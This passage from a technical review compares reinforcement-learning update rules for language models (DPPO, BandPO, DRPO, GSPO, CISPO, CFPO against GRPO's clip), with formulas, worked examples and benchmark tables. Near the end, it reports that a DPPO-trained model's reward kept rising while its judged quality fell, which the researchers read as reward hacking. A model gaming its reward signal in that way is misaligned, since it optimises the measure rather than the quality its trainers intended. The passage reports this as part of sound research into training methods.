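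In further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence between successive policies was similar for the two methods. The extra stability therefore doesn't seem to come from a smaller average change per iteration. But Çağatan and colleagues didn't lower GRPO's learning rate when they added epochs, so it's unclear whether GRPO would have stayed stable at 16 epochs with a lower one.

### Measuring how much probability moves

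Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), from Qi and colleagues, masks token gradients as PPO does but uses a different test. It removes a token's gradient if the ratio has moved in the direction the advantage favors and the divergence between the sampling and current policies in that context exceeds a threshold δ. Replacing the divergence with |r − 1| gives PPO's rule.

Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so Qi and colleagues use two approximations. The binary one compares the sampled token with everything else. With p as the token's probability under the sampling policy and q under the current one,

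binary total variation = |p − q|,

binary KL = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The top-K approximation tracks the K most likely tokens and the sampled one, and groups all other tokens into one category. Neither approximation can exceed the true divergence.

In the earlier example, the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" changed from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a total variation of 0.20. If the model sampled "maybe", the binary estimate is only 0.10. The top-K estimate with K = 1 also includes "yes" and gives the correct 0.20. With δ = 0.15 and a positive advantage, only the top-K version masks "maybe".

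The binary version still looks only at the sampled token, so it misses probability that moves between other tokens, just as the clip does. What changes is how far each token may move. Binary total variation is equivalent to a clip with ε replaced by δ/p. The table gives the probability at which a token's gradient stops, using thresholds from Qi and colleagues' experiments:

| Starting probability | Advantage | Clip, ε = 0.2 | Binary total variation, δ = 0.15 | Binary KL, δ = 0.05 |
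|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | positive | 0.0012 | 0.151 | 0.054 |
| 0.10 | positive | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | positive | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | negative | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | negative | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Both versions are much looser than the clip for rare tokens and somewhat stricter for very common ones. However, Qi and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for total variation in four of their five large experiments. A token with a negative advantage can then lose up to 0.2 in probability, while the clip allows it to lose at most 0.2 × p. At that setting DPPO is never stricter than the clip about downward moves, so if it performs better, the reason must be something other than tighter limits on those moves.

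### What DPPO's experiments test

Qi and colleagues first asked whether training needs any limit when the learning rate is very low. They used the solvable problems from their test of truncated weights and took four gradient steps per batch. The policy gradient with ratio weights and no mask collapsed, while DPPO reached nearly perfect training accuracy.

Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest mask that would prevent the collapse. Masking tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, and these made up at most 0.5 per cent of the updates. A threshold of 0.8 masked too few tokens to prevent the collapse, and the 0.5 threshold also failed when they measured the fall from the trainer's recomputed probabilities. They suspect that strongly penalising a high-probability token damages what the model has learned.

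This is good evidence for having some limit, but it doesn't favor a limit on the change in probability over a limit on the ratio. If a token's probability falls by 0.5 or more, its ratio is at most 0.5, so an ordinary ratio clip computed from the same probabilities would have masked that token too.

Another experiment bears more directly on the choice of measure. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and a raised upper bound, and removed the clip only for tokens with a starting probability below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster. They also removed one bound at a time for these tokens:

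- Without the upper bound, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly faster.
- Without the lower bound, learning was much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed.
- Without either, learning was both fast and stable.

DPPO loosens both bounds for rare tokens. The result also suggests that loosening the lower bound speeds up learning more than raising the upper one, and DAPO raises only the upper bound.

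The large experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five set-ups. Four used 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. One of these four used routing replay, and another trained only small matrices added to the model. The fifth set-up used an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO had a clip range of 0.8 to 1.27, and every method measured its limit relative to the probabilities from the program that generated the responses. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher scores in all five set-ups, and GRPO collapsed in one.

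Top-K with 20 tokens did no better than the binary version in the one set-up where Qi and colleagues compared them, even though it estimates the divergence more accurately. The binary version may therefore be good enough. DPPO's success seems to come more from letting rare tokens move further than from measuring the whole distribution.

### BandPO's bounds

Li and colleagues reached much the same rule in BandPO by another route. Like TRGPPO on simulated robots, BandPO derives each clip range from a limit on the divergence. In the most extreme policy within that limit, the other tokens keep their relative proportions, so the bounds depend only on the sampled token's probability p. They are the two solutions for r of

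p × f(r) + (1 − p) × f((1 − rp)/(1 − p)) = δ,

where f is the function that defines the divergence. For total variation, f(u) is ½|u − 1| and the solutions are 1 − δ/p and 1 + δ/p, the same as in DPPO's binary version. For the KL divergence from the sampling policy, f(u) is −log u + u − 1, and the left side reduces to the binary KL formula.

BandPO's experiments are therefore close to a second test of DPPO's rule by a different group. Li and colleagues trained four models with the KL version, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and four gradient steps per batch. The table averages accuracy over 32 attempts on three sets of competition problems, in per cent:

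| Model | GRPO | GRPO with Clip-Higher | BandPO, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

BandPO scored highest each time, beating the better baseline by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The experiments included three values of δ on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models but only one clip range for each baseline. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the other two values of δ scored 20.4 and 20.3, slightly below Clip-Higher, so the gain there depended on choosing δ well. On the 7-billion-parameter model, every value of δ beat both baselines.

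BandPO masked about as many tokens overall as the ordinary clip, but almost none of them were unlikely tokens that had reached the upper bound. Entropy ended at about 0.2 with BandPO, compared with 0.02 with GRPO. It therefore seems to matter more which tokens lose their gradients than how many do.

Another variant supports BandPO's stricter bounds for likely tokens. Loosening them to match Clip-Higher lowered the average slightly on every model, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

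### A smooth version of DPPO

Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), which Yao and colleagues proposed in June 2026, is a refinement of DPPO. It accepts DPPO's measure of distance but objects to the mask, because a masked token gets no pull back. It therefore adds the starting probability p to SPO's penalty:

r·A − |A| × p × (r − 1)² / (2δ).

The gradient factor is r·A times a weight. When the ratio has moved in the direction the advantage favors, this weight is 1 − |q − p|/δ. It falls to zero at DPPO's boundary and becomes negative beyond it.

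The extra factor matters most for rare tokens. If a token with positive advantage rises in probability from 0.001 to 0.003, its ratio is 3. SPO with ε = 0.2 multiplies the token's gradient by −9, even though its probability has risen by only 0.002. DRPO with δ = 0.2 multiplies the gradient by 0.99. Such tokens aren't negligible, since 7.8 per cent of the tokens that Yao and colleagues sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 1 per cent or less.

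The experiments compared five methods in six mathematics set-ups, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. Two of the set-ups used 8-bit numbers, which increased the mismatch between the generating and training programs, and GRPO and SPO often collapsed there. DPPO was stable on the 30-billion-parameter model but often learned more slowly than DRPO, which matched or beat the best baseline in all six set-ups.

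SPO collapsed, although Çağatan and colleagues found the same formula stable. One likely reason is that a mismatch can produce extreme ratios on rare tokens, and SPO's penalty magnifies them. Pulling the policy back may therefore help only if the measure of how far it has moved is reliable.

Yao and colleagues attribute DRPO's advantage mainly to the pull back from outside the boundary, because a version that applied the penalty only there did about as well. But they give the threshold as 12.5 for both SPO and DRPO. If this is the δ in the formula, the weight cannot become negative, because no probability can change by more than 1. Every weight would lie between 0.92 and 1.08, and DRPO would behave almost as if it had no limit. If 12.5 is instead a multiplier on the penalty, the pull does occur, but the two methods used the same value for penalties on very different scales.

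The method with no limit did well in some of the six set-ups, but its accuracy dropped during training in three. On a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 25 to 17 per cent. Four researchers worked on both DPPO and DRPO, so these results don't independently confirm DPPO.

### One ratio per response

GSPO changes the unit instead of the measure. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that the correction should apply to whole responses because the reward does. It uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios,

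s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T),

and clips s, so the response keeps all its gradients or loses all of them.

In a four-token response with a positive advantage and token ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, token clipping at ε = 0.2 masks only the first token. The product of the ratios is 1.08, so their geometric mean, s, is about 1.019. That is above the range the Qwen team used, roughly 0.9997 to 1.0004, so clipping on s would mask all four tokens.

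The range has to be this narrow because the mean of many log ratios is close to zero. If independent log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.05, their mean over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.0016. If one token in a 1,000-token response had a ratio of 1.5 and all the others had a ratio of 1, s would rise to 1.000405, which is enough to mask the whole response.

Opposite changes, however, cancel out. If half the ratios are 1.3 and the other half are 1/1.3, s is exactly 1 and GSPO masks nothing, although every token's probability has changed considerably. The simplest estimate of KL divergence has the same weakness, because it is the average log ratio with the sign reversed.

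The Qwen team reported that GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently. Clip fractions therefore can't be compared between methods that clip different units, such as tokens and whole responses. The team attributes the result to noise in GRPO's token-level gradients, but GSPO changes both how gradients are weighted and which tokens are clipped, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

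### Keeping every gradient

CISPO, introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), keeps every token's gradient. It caps the ratio at C and uses the result as a fixed weight, so the gradient factor is min(r, C) × A. With an advantage of 1 and C = 5, a token with a ratio of 1.5 has a factor of 1.5 instead of PPO's zero, and a token with a ratio of 50 has a factor of 5. *MiniMax-M1* argues that PPO's clip was removing rare but important tokens that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "However" and "Wait".

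Qi and colleagues listed the 50 tokens that GRPO masked most often in a 4-billion-parameter model, separately for positive and negative advantages. The lists include "Wait" and "Since", as well as numbers and mathematical symbols. But they also include "the" and the comma, which suggests that the raw counts partly reflect how common a token is. Comparing the counts with each token's overall frequency would better show whether the clip masks reasoning words disproportionately.

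They object that CISPO ignores the trust region, because a token keeps its gradient however far the policy has moved. In their test with solvable problems, CISPO was one of the methods with truncated weights that collapsed early. In the large experiments, it collapsed without routing replay, and it also declined on one benchmark with the 8-billion-parameter model.

A much larger independent comparison, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), favored CISPO. The study, known as ScaleRL, fitted curves that predict how a model's accuracy grows with training compute. CISPO and GSPO both reached a higher accuracy ceiling than DAPO's clipped loss, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

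These findings are compatible if CISPO is stable in some set-ups but not others. Because CISPO has no mask, its stability depends on other ways of keeping the policy close to the one that generated the samples, such as small steps, fresh samples and a small numerical mismatch. Under these conditions, CISPO may benefit from the gradients that PPO discards, but it has no protection if one of them fails.

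### Equal tuning

A replacement for the token-ratio test can look better because the clip range was badly tuned for the task. ScaleRL addressed part of this problem by varying the clipping settings. Changing the upper bound changed the maximum performance reached with DAPO's loss, while CISPO was much less sensitive to its cap.

Qi and colleagues also compared several settings on the 30-billion-parameter base model, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. They varied DPPO's threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 for total variation and from 0.05 to 0.15 for KL, and tried several upper bounds for GRPO. Every DPPO setting beat every GRPO setting, so a poorly chosen upper bound is unlikely to explain GRPO's worse results. But they kept GRPO's lower bound at 0.8 throughout, and they had found in their experiment on rare tokens that the lower bound mattered more for learning speed.

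A larger gap is that the CFPO, BandPO and DPPO comparisons used the same learning rate for the clipped baseline and its replacement in each set-up. SPO weakens gradients inside the range and DPPO restores gradients for rare tokens, so the best learning rate could differ between methods. On simulated robots, the best rate without the clip was at least five times lower than with it. DPPO's gains over GRPO have persisted after some tuning of the clip range, but it's not known whether they would persist if the learning rate were tuned separately for each method.

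### Results in preference RLHF

The BandPO and DRPO experiments used only mathematics problems, and the original comparisons for GSPO and CISPO were also on reasoning tasks. Of the replacements covered here, only CFPO and DPPO were also compared with the clip under a learned reward model.

Çağatan and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Their baseline combined the clip with RLOO's advantages, and both methods used the software's default settings, including a very weak reference penalty (β = 0.0001). The first three rows of the table are scores from AI judges:

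| Measure | Starting model | Clip | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six tests of general ability | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

CFPO kept more of the model's earlier abilities, and its responses didn't grow longer during training as the clipped baseline's did. The pattern was similar without the reference penalty. But CFPO's reward also rose more slowly, so some of the benefit may come from optimising the reward less. A lower learning rate or stopping earlier might have given the baseline the same benefit.

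DPPO, by contrast, increased reward faster than GRPO on both Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct when Qi and colleagues trained them with a learned reward model. In a further run with the Qwen model, DPPO's reward was 51.3 after 150 steps and GRPO's was 36.7. DPPO won 79.9 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons and GRPO won 72.2 per cent, or 80.9 and 77.1 per cent after adjusting for length.

DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3 by step 450, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval than the step-150 checkpoint, which Qi and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. Controlling the distance from the sampling policy did not prevent this, and the clip doesn't prevent it either.

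Neither study compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model. CFPO may have kept more abilities because it had moved less, and DPPO may have scored higher at step 150 because it had moved further towards the best point. Comparing the methods at equal KL, as Gao and colleagues did for different penalty strengths, would show whether one update rule is better or they only move the policy at different speeds.
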